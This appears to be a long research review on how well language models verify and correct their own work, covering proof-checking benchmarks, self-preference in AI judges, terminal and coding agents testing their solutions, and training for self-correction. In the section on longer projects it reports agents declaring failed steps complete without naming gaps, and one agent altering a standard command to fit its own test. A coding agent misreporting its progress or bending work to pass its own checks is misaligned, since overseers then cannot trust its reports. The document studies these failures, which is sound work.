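Software tests can usually show whether code is right. Proofs and prose rarely come with such tests, so researchers rely on expert graders, programs that check simple rules, or other models. The method they choose affects how much their results can show.

### Olympiad proofs checked step by step

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems. Human annotators, most of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, marked 1,080 steps right and 780 wrong. A step that relied on an earlier mistake counted as wrong even if its own logic was sound.

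The same three models then checked the solutions. The table combines their results on solutions from all three, so roughly a third of what each model checked was its own work.

| Checker | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 21.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 21.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 56.3% | 41.1% |

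The last column is lower because a checker can reject a solution by rejecting any one step, even if that step isn't the faulty one. When Pandit and colleagues asked for the first wrong step instead, GPT-5 identified it in 63% of the wrong solutions, Gemini in 53% and Claude in 26%.

Pandit and colleagues write that Claude overwhelmingly answered "correct" no matter who wrote the solution. Their figures imply that it accepted about 80% of all steps, while the annotators accepted 58%. Claude was lenient, but it still rejected 44% of the wrong steps. GPT-4.1 rejected only 14% of them and Llama-3.3-70B only 10%.

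Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been harder to find. If Gemini were also lenient towards its own mistakes, its detection rate would drop more than GPT-5's on those solutions, but the paper's tables don't give the size of either drop.

Claude caught its own errors more readily than the other two models' errors, which doesn't fit the idea that models are lenient towards their own mistakes. It was the weakest of the three at solving the problems, with four fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three checkers, including Claude, found its errors the easiest to catch.

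Gemini also accepted more of its own correct steps (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%). Models that answered questions about medical images similarly favoured their own answers, whether right or wrong.

### Newer models still accept invalid proofs

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models and whole proofs. Experts judged 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, and the models then had to say whether each proof was valid.

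| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% |

These false acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues removed proofs that were easy to judge and kept plausible ones that a smaller model judged inconsistently across repeated attempts.

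The difference between Claude and GPT resembles the one in code review, where Claude models accepted most wrong code and GPT models rejected a lot of correct code. In 94 of the 95 cases where GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof, it had mistaken something harmless for a serious error, such as a conventional omission or unusual notation.

Checkers also rejected some invalid proofs for the wrong reasons. Kong and colleagues used another model to compare each checker's reasons with the experts'. When they counted only rejections with sound reasons, the share of invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected fell from 73% to 55%.

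On the 31 problems the experiment used for both writing and checking, models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more of the invalid ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78. This would be expected if checking depends on the same knowledge as solving, so it bears on the view that models miss errors because they would make the same ones. The experiment doesn't separate a model's own proofs from other models' proofs.

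GPT-5.5's mistakes complicate that explanation. Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, accounted for 2% of its own failed proofs but 22% of the invalid proofs it accepted. The percentages come from different sets of proofs, so they aren't directly comparable, but a model can evidently overlook errors of a kind it rarely makes.

### A model's own proofs and other models' proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison of how models judge their own proofs and those of other models. Thirteen human judges, all former competitors at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked more than 5,000 model-written proofs. Four of the models that wrote proofs also judged a test set containing their own proofs and each other's.

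A simple comparison of a model's accuracy on its own and other proofs could mislead, because some models are better judges and some write proofs that are harder to judge. The published grid of results makes it possible to allow for both:

expected accuracy = judge's average + author's average − overall average

The judge's average is its accuracy on proofs by all four authors, and the author's average is the four judges' accuracy on its proofs. The table shows the result of this formula for each model's judgements of its own proofs.

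| Model | Expected accuracy on own proofs | Actual accuracy on own proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.3% | 79.4% |
| o4-mini | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| o3 | 83.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 82.1% | 84.4% |

Three of the four models judged their own proofs less accurately than expected, by 3 to 6 points, and Qwen did slightly better than expected. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes. That is plausible, but rejecting valid proofs also lowers accuracy, so the lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models missed more of their own errors. Because the test set contained only 292 proofs, differences of this size could partly be noise.

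The models also rarely admitted failure when they wrote the proofs. They said they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and o3 wrote all but five of those. A model that submits a wrong proof without comment has in effect already approved it, although nobody asked it to check the proof separately.

*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) found that models showed almost no favouritism towards proofs from their own family. Experts and seven models scored proofs by five models from 0 to 1. After the researchers allowed for the experts' scores and each judge's strictness, the model judges scored proofs from their own family between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher than other proofs.

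General leniency was a much bigger problem. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38% of the proofs that the experts had rejected, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%.

This result is limited evidence about self-checking because only one of the seven judges, Gemini 3.0 Pro, had also written proofs. The other same-family pairs involved different models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 judging Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate also combines good and bad proofs, so it could miss leniency that applies only to errors.

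Family comparisons can also mislead in the other direction. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges appeared to favour medical answers from their own model family, but the calculation included models' judgments of their own answers. It therefore can't show that the other model in the family has the preference independently.

*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim about proofs from research papers in theoretical computer science. It reports that models assess their own proofs badly but other models' proofs fairly well. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated checks were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Checks by a different model separated right proofs from wrong ones well, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90.

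Those two figures measure different things. Unanimous approval isn't a mistake if the proof is right, and 54% of the proofs from the system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro were right. Still, unanimous votes give little help in ranking the accepted proofs. But Paparas and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the model's checks of its own proofs, which their comparison needs.

Studies of proofs therefore provide strong evidence that many models accept wrong work, and weaker evidence that they accept their own wrong work more readily than others'. The most careful comparisons have produced conflicting results on whether it matters who wrote the proof, and none isolates that effect for invalid proofs.

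### Accepting a correction to a draft

A model that favors its own writing should resist corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word, so no human or model had to decide whether a correction was valid.

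Four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote drafts. Guey and Bougault kept 85 drafts that broke at least one instruction and found one small edit for each that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. They then offered the edit in two settings:

- *Author.* The model that wrote the draft saw the edit in the same conversation, with its draft in its previous turn.
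- *Fresh model.* A model from another family saw the task, the draft and the edit in a new conversation.

Neither model knew that a program had verified the edit. Authors rejected 15.3% of the edits and fresh models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points. Authors were slightly more willing to accept corrections, but the 95% interval (−12.9 to +2.7 points) includes zero.

Guey and Bougault state that their experiment can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points. The upper end of the interval would set a tighter limit on stubbornness, with the models that wrote the drafts rejecting at most 2.7 points more edits than fresh models. But the interval accounts only for chance variation between drafts, and the comparison has another weakness.

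The fresh model always came from a different family, so the result also depends on how strict each model is in general. In all four families, the models that wrote the drafts rejected between 14% and 18% of the edits. The fresh models rejected 9% of the edits to GPT-4o mini's drafts but 44% of those to Llama's. Llama therefore seems open to correction mostly because Guey and Bougault compared it with strict models. Such a comparison could hide a model's real reluctance to accept edits to its own draft. Having every model judge the edits to every draft would largely solve this problem.

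The reasons the models gave for rejecting edits also show little sign of attachment to their own answers. In 38 of 39 rejections, the model objected to a flaw in the edit, and in the other it simply preferred the original. One rejected edit added a required name to a limerick but broke its rhyme scheme. The program would have missed that flaw because it checked only the listed instructions, so some of these rejections may have been good judgement. GPT-4o mini classified the reasons, and a stated reason may not be what caused the rejection.

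The main limit is that every edit was valid. A model that accepts any suggestion would have scored perfectly, so the high acceptance rate could come from the same readiness to yield that makes some models abandon right answers. The models also received corrections, whereas a model checking its own work has to find the fault first. The results are good evidence against strong attachment to a draft, at least in these models and for simple instructions, but little evidence of whether the models would have noticed the faults themselves.

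### Making the same kind of mistake again

Open-ended tasks have many acceptable answers, so a model can replace a bad answer with a different one that makes the same mistake. In the trick-question experiment by Weatherhead and colleagues, 484 of the 567 failed replacements (85.4%) had the same type of mistake as the original.

Much of that repetition would happen by chance, because a few types of fault were very common. If 86% of all failures involved copying an existing question and the other 14% involved unclear wording, two unrelated failures would have the same type of fault about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). Weatherhead and colleagues estimated a chance rate of 74.7% from the actual mix of faults in each version of the task. The models therefore repeated a type of fault about 11 percentage points more often than they would by chance.

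That excess is real but far smaller than 85.4% makes it seem. The figure also excludes replacements that succeeded, so it isn't the share of all first failures that the models repeated.

The task had two forms. In one, models invented questions, and the share of valid questions rose from 17% to 28% after the second attempt. In the other, they looked for existing trick questions outside a well-known psychological test, and the share rose from 29% to 60%. Models were also less likely to repeat the same type of fault when looking for existing questions than when inventing them.

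In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini came close to confirming its first answer. It chose a well-known puzzle about a growing patch of lily pads and wrongly said that the puzzle wasn't part of the test. On its next attempt, it defended the choice and submitted the same puzzle again. In its reasoning, the model had repeated the rule against copying but failed to apply it.

Much of the improvement may have come from trying again. Models did about as well when asked only for a replacement as when given keywords or step-by-step instructions they had written after the failure. An explanation of the failure helped slightly more on average.

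Three models judged whether each question was valid, and a question failed if any of them found a fault. People checked a fifth of the sample and agreed with the models only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The experiment also never had models repair another model's questions, so it can't show whether they were worse at repairing their own.

### Grading writing and conversations about images

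Even when there is no agreed right answer, researchers can measure whether a judge scores its own work higher than other judges do. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judge models in several languages, measures the gap between each judge's preference for a related model's text and the preference in human labels. It then subtracts the same gap for six unrelated judges, which removes any general tendency of models to rate that text higher than people do. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and writer, meaning that the judge favoured the related model's text.

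Most of those pairs involved models from the same family, and only two judges assessed text from exactly the same model. The result is therefore better evidence that models prefer familiar kinds of writing than that they favor their own output.

*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) gives a full comparison for vision-language models, which take in images and text. Eleven models graded their own conversations and each other's. The researchers subtracted each judge's general leniency and each model's average quality, as the formula for proofs adjusts for judges and authors.

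All eleven models favoured their own work, by an average of 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. The smallest preference was 0.5 points and the largest was 12.9, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model in the study. A weak model may miss faults that stronger judges see, so this large preference need not come from the model recognising its own work.

Differences in leniency were far larger than the average self-preference. The most generous judge's average score was 32 points above the strictest judge's. Letting each model grade itself would therefore produce misleading rankings, mainly because the judges have different standards and, to a lesser extent, because of self-preference.

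None of these models judged images it had generated, so the experiment doesn't give a confirmation rate for image generators. Rates for text or for questions about existing images can't be used instead. Some image generators can only produce images, so a separate model has to check their output, which doesn't count as self-checking.

Researchers could test a combined model, which both draws and reads pictures, much as they would a coding model. They could ask for a picture of exactly three red cubes, have people count the cubes in each picture, and show the failed pictures to the model that drew them and to other models. The model would show an own-error excess if it approved its own failed pictures more often than comparable failures by other models.

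### Results across the tasks

Readers can't use the table below to rank the tasks by how strongly models favour their own work. A high percentage is good for verdicts on proofs but bad for rejected corrections, and a 5-point difference in one measure isn't meaningfully larger than a 2.6-point difference in another. Also, only some of the measures are limited to wrong work.

| Task | Measure | Result for own work | Comparison |
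|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proof steps | Share of wrong steps caught | Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the fewest in its own solutions | GPT-5 also caught the fewest in Gemini's |
| Competition proofs | Verdicts matching human judges | 77% to 84% | 82% to 84% expected from judge and author averages |
| University proofs | Change in score on a 0–1 scale | −0.014 to +0.033, same family | Other families, after adjustment for quality and strictness |
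| Text revision | Valid corrections rejected | 15.3% | 20.4% by fresh models |
| Trick questions | Failed replacements with the same type of fault | 85.4% | 74.7% expected by chance, no test on others' work |
| Vision-language conversations | Adjusted score out of 100 | +2.6 points on average | 0 on average for other models' conversations |

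## Whether tests, new sessions and training improve self-checks

There are already signs that changing how models check their answers helps them catch errors, which suggests that they don't approve wrong answers because of a fixed trait. Adding "Wait" got Tsui's models to correct most of the errors planted in their own turn, and the repair that Jin and colleagues devised for medical images lowered the share of wrong answers the models approved. But with both methods, the model could rely only on what it already knew. Developers can also let a model test its answer by running it, have it review the answer in a new session, or train it to check better.

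### Agents that can run their solutions

A *terminal agent* is a model that carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the output. It can run its solution and see the result, so it is not limited to intrinsic self-correction.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten agents three times each on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks. Three models, including one of the ten agents (GLM-5.2), read the record of each run and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked that solution, and what the first round of checks showed. The final score can't show whether the first solution was right, so Luo and colleagues replayed the agent's commands up to the marked point on a fresh machine and ran the official grader there.

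In one run, an agent had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It wrote a full proof and ran the checker, which reported an error in one step. The agent rewrote that step and the proof passed. The replay confirmed that the first version was wrong.

| Measure | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| First solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1% to 100% |
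| Wrong first solutions detected | 61.4% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Detected errors repaired | 49.4% | 23.7% to 75.7% |
| Right first solutions that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8% to 93.1% |
| Solutions passing the check that were right | 51.5% | 29.8% to 67.3% |

The agents almost always checked their work, though their instructions didn't require it. When a check showed an error, the solution was wrong 92.7% of the time. But the checks missed nearly four in ten wrong solutions, and the agents fixed only half of the errors they found.

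The 51.5% figure understates how well the checks worked, because only 31.9% of first solutions were right. Out of 1,000 first solutions, about 319 would be right, and 288 of those would pass the check. About 263 of the 681 wrong ones would also pass. A pass therefore raised the chance that a solution was right from about 32% to just over 50%. If 90% of first solutions had been right, about 95% of those that passed the same checks would have been right.

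Work after the first complete solution raised average accuracy by 25.4 percentage points, to 57.3%. By the same calculation as for the reasoning traces, at least 17% of the weakest agent's wrong first solutions ended up right. This minimum was between 56% and 62% for the four strongest agents, and never above 10% for reasoning models on AIME 2025.

That comparison favours the agents, because the first complete solution in a terminal may be a draft that the agent always meant to test. The study also had no version in which agents couldn't run their solutions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from running them. The three models that labelled the runs also made mistakes, getting all the main labels right 77% to 87% of the time on 20 runs that people had checked.

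The detection rate probably understates how many errors the agents eventually found. Repairing errors found in the first round of checks accounts for only about 18.5 of the 25.4 points. Later rounds, which Luo and colleagues didn't classify, probably produced much of the rest.

### Tests that repeat a misreading

A test compares what a program does with what someone decided it should do. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over $100, and an agent misreads this as $100 or more. It writes code that discounts an order of exactly $100, then a test that checks for the discount. The test passes because the code and the test contain the same misreading. This is another example of the fourth view, but here the model repeats its error in a test instead of a second answer.

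In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a passing test run misleads coding agents. Ten agents built 73 software features in 263 stages, each time extending their own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results. In almost three-quarters of stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

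Once the previous stage's result was known, the agent's own test results added almost nothing to predictions of whether the next stage would succeed. After a stage that passed, the next stage succeeded 70.2% of the time, or 71.3% if the agent's own tests passed. After a stage that failed, it succeeded 22.6% of the time, or 24.5% if the agent's own tests passed. Agents usually keep working until their tests pass, so a final pass does little to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

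More thorough testing helped only somewhat. Agents passed the hidden tests in 54.9% of stages when their own checks covered every stated requirement, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages with no earlier failure in which the agent had checked every requirement and passed its own tests but still failed the hidden ones. Faulty logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures. The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 such stages, the specifications stated or implied the expected result in 46, and the starting code implied it in the other 14.

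The agents also failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so finding errors was a bigger obstacle than repairing them.

The agents didn't always reconsider after a failed test either. The last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent blamed something unrelated or a fault that was already there. It ran the same test on the starting code to confirm this only 23 times. Some of these explanations were probably correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failed self-test still passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour.

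Agents on longer projects also tend to declare success too soon. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models 69 projects of 5 to 15 steps and allowed two to four hours for each step. In 52% of failed steps, the agent's final report described the work as complete and named no failing check or missing requirement. In another 26%, the agent named specific gaps and stopped anyway, typically with more than an hour left.

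The Claude models were more candid than the others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Claude Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model exceeded 37%. When Opus 5.5 reported that a step was complete, the step had failed 26% of the time, compared with 82% for Grok 4.7. Claude models had approved most of the wrong code in the BOBA experiment, so a model that reviews code leniently can still report gaps in its own project fairly honestly.

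The three studies measured different signals, but each can be compared with the share of all solutions that were right.

| Study | Signal | Right when the signal appeared | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | First check found no error | 51.5% | 31.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Last self-test passed | 52.7% | 50.4% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Agent reported the step complete, with no gaps | 43% | 35% |

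Tests seem to help most when the expected result comes from somewhere other than the agent. In one of Zeng and colleagues' projects, on the encryption protocol TLS, Claude Opus 5.5 built an established set of conformance tests in a successful run and fixed the bugs they exposed, while Gemini 4 Argon, in a failed run, tested its code against only one existing program. In a mail project, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the arguments in a standard command to match a test it had written itself, although the standard was among its files. These are chosen examples, not a controlled comparison, but they fit the figures from FeatureArc.

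### Reviewing the work in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) tested whether a new session helps a model find errors. Song's study of second models took its 30 pieces of work, all in Korean, and their 150 planted errors from this experiment. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the work, reviewed each piece three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews.

The table leaves out the same-session run that Song excluded. *Recall* is the share of the 150 planted errors that a review found, and *precision* is the share of its findings that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

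| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, work and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The small difference in F1 between a new session and a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. The only clear result is that the new session beat a second review in the original session. That second review mostly added false alarms.

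The first version of the paper made a much wider claim. It tested only the first run, where the new session scored 37.2%, and wrongly stated that the same ranking held in all three runs. The new session scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. Including the excluded run would have made the new session significantly better than all three alternatives, so the wider claim depended on records from that run, which may not be real model output.

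Language also complicates the comparison, because the reviews in new sessions were mostly in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean. The scoring program compared the wording of both with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the new sessions' scores. But the model may also review better in English, which would have raised them. It is unclear which effect was larger.

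A new session also didn't seem to change which errors the model could find. Song compared pairs of reviews in the later study that added other companies' models. Of the errors found by either a new-session review or a same-session one, both found about 60%. The overlap was 52% for two new-session reviews and 46% for a new-session review paired with one by GPT-5.4. Lower overlap can also arise when one reviewer finds more errors, but this pattern is expected under the fourth view, since a new session leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A new session can still remove leniency that comes from the conversation, as it did when models rated their own patches.

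Song also used the method on the paper. One new session found 15 errors in the draft, and another found ten problems with the references, including invented co-authors. Both missed two figures wrongly attributed to Tsui. Song removed them only after checking each citation against its source.

### Training models to correct themselves

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training a model on examples of corrections can teach it not to correct itself. They worked with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. After each answer, they told the model that there might be an error and that it should correct any it found.

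The table shows results before and after three kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| Training examples | First accuracy | Second accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| The model's successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 19.6% | 5.4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
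| The same pairs, plus right answers left right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Without training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 10% of its wrong answers. Training on the last set stopped both kinds of change. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then leave it mostly unchanged. The first view attributes this behaviour to models in general, but here it came from the training data.

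Kumar and colleagues also found that as training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed collection of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Its errors had changed, so the training examples no longer matched them.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. The first stage rewards correct second answers and penalizes the model if its first answers move far from what they were before training. This stops the model from improving only its first answers. The second stage rewards both answers, with a bonus when the second improves on the first.

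Training with SCoRe turned the 11.2-point loss on the second attempt into a 4.4-point gain, mostly because the model confirmed more of its right answers. Changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% of problems to 1.4%. Changes from wrong to right must have risen only from 4.6% to 5.8%, so the model hadn't become much better at finding mistakes.

Luo and colleagues address the same mismatch differently in terminal agents. A smaller model, the student, works on a task until it has a complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then takes over with the same history and files, checks the solution, repairs any fault and checks again. Luo and colleagues keep only the runs that pass the official grader and train the student to imitate only the part that GLM-5.2 wrote. The student therefore learns to check solutions like its own.

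They compared this with ordinary training on complete GLM-5.2 runs, using the same tasks and number of examples, about 7,500 per student.

| Student | Before training | Complete teacher runs | Teacher takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The takeover method raised scores by 9.74 to 16.85 points. On software issues from SWE-bench, which were not among the training tasks, training on complete runs lowered scores by 6 to 26 points. On the same issues, the takeover method lowered one student model's score by 2.2 points and raised the other two by 2.2 and 4.3 points.

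Better checking accounts for only part of the improvement. On average, the student models' first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, and their gain after the first solution grew by 7.2 points. They changed a correct solution to a wrong one in under 2% of runs. Some of what they learned may have been GLM-5.2's general skill, but training on complete runs also passed on that skill and worked less well.

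The idea that models learn best from their own mistakes has weaker support. Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% when Luo and colleagues started the training runs with its own solutions, compared with 29.2% when they used solutions by GLM-5.2. Solutions by two other Qwen models gave results in between, but repeated runs varied so much that the order isn't certain. The idea might explain why Kang and colleagues saw no benefit from adding corrective traces, since other models had written them.

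### Choosing when to accept a revision

Without retraining a model, a developer can decide when to let it revise its answers. Zhang compared three policies across 82 combinations of model and test: always keep the first answer, always accept the revision, or use a *gate*. The gate is a small program that decides whether to request a revision based on the first answer, including how confident the model was. The tests were BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, in which the model judges whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim.

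Accepting every revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. By Lee's formula, revising at those rates raises accuracy only if the starting accuracy is below about 65%. Only 17.4% of the model's first answers were right, so its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 80%, it would have fallen by 8.3 points. The 17.4% is suspiciously low for this model, so some of the first answers were probably cut short or unreadable.

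A gate can do better than always keeping or always revising the first answer when some of a model's revisions help and others hurt. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% when it kept every answer, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. On GSM8K, the gate gave Llama-3.1-8B little advantage over always revising, with scores of 43.6% and 43.0%.

Gates can also block helpful revisions. Revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%, but its gate left the score at 56.1%. Zhang also used a procedure to pick one of the three policies for each combination. In ten cases, the result was worse than never revising.

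Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. The surviving files don't prove that every gate was tested on questions it hadn't seen during training, and a gate tested on its training questions would look better than it is. The counts of answers gained and lost are more reliable because they don't depend on the gates. Before allowing a model to revise its answers, developers can make the same counts on a sample of the actual task to measure how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it replaces right ones with wrong ones.

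The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions to reconsider the same first answers on BoolQ. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral instruction lowered it the least. When the instructions pushed models to switch, they changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### Whether stronger models correct fewer of their errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports that more accurate models are worse at fixing their own mistakes, and calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Three older models attempted 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then were shown their wrong solutions and asked to verify them and correct any errors.

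| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6% to 35% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22% to 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20% to 34% |

The evidence for a paradox is weak. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and three more corrections would have put it level with GPT-3.5. The intervals overlap widely, and only one of the three models was strong. Li also gave the models only their wrong solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the models would have made wrong in response to the same request.

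Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model can easily fix an arithmetic slip on a second look, but if it misunderstood the question, it reaches the same answer again. In Li's data, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models labelled their own errors, and nobody checked the labels. DeepSeek's percentages also can't be based on all 30 of its errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22% or to the 44% given for misread problems.

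A model can correct more of its errors than it detects. Claude 3 Haiku called only 10% of its wrong solutions incorrect when asked for a verdict, but corrected 29% of them when asked to revise. It may have made many of those corrections just by solving the problem again. Li also reports that every model did worse when told where it had located its own error, but the figures show DeepSeek improving from five corrections to eight.

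A fair test of the explanation has to hold the questions constant, because strong models fail on harder questions. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models write solutions and check those of every model, including their own. To compare how well the models caught errors on the same questions, they used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once.

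Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. This pattern held for nearly all checkers and in all three subject areas. Weaker models' solutions more often contained visible faults, such as contradictions, while stronger models tended to make a mistake early and then build a tidy, consistent argument on it.

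Checkers were more likely to reject correct answers when the question was hard, often because they had worked out a wrong answer of their own to compare against. Difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they caught. Li's idea of deeper errors therefore has some support, but these errors seem hard to catch as much because they look convincing as because the question is hard. Other models also miss them, so the weakness isn't specific to self-checking.

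The terminal agents' results suggest that stronger models do not also *correct* fewer of their errors. The last column of the table, the product of the two before it, is the share of wrong first solutions that the agent detected in its first check and then repaired.

| Agent | First solutions right | Wrong ones detected | Detected ones repaired | Detected and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 23.7% | 16% |
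| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 25.4% | 18% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 55.0% | 35% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 75.7% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 71.2% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 75.5% | 37% |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their wrong solutions, as Li's explanation predicts. But they were so much better at repairs that they fixed more than twice as large a share of all their wrong solutions as the weakest agent did. Terminal agents can run their solutions, while Li's models could only reread theirs, so the paradox might still hold for answers that a model can't test.
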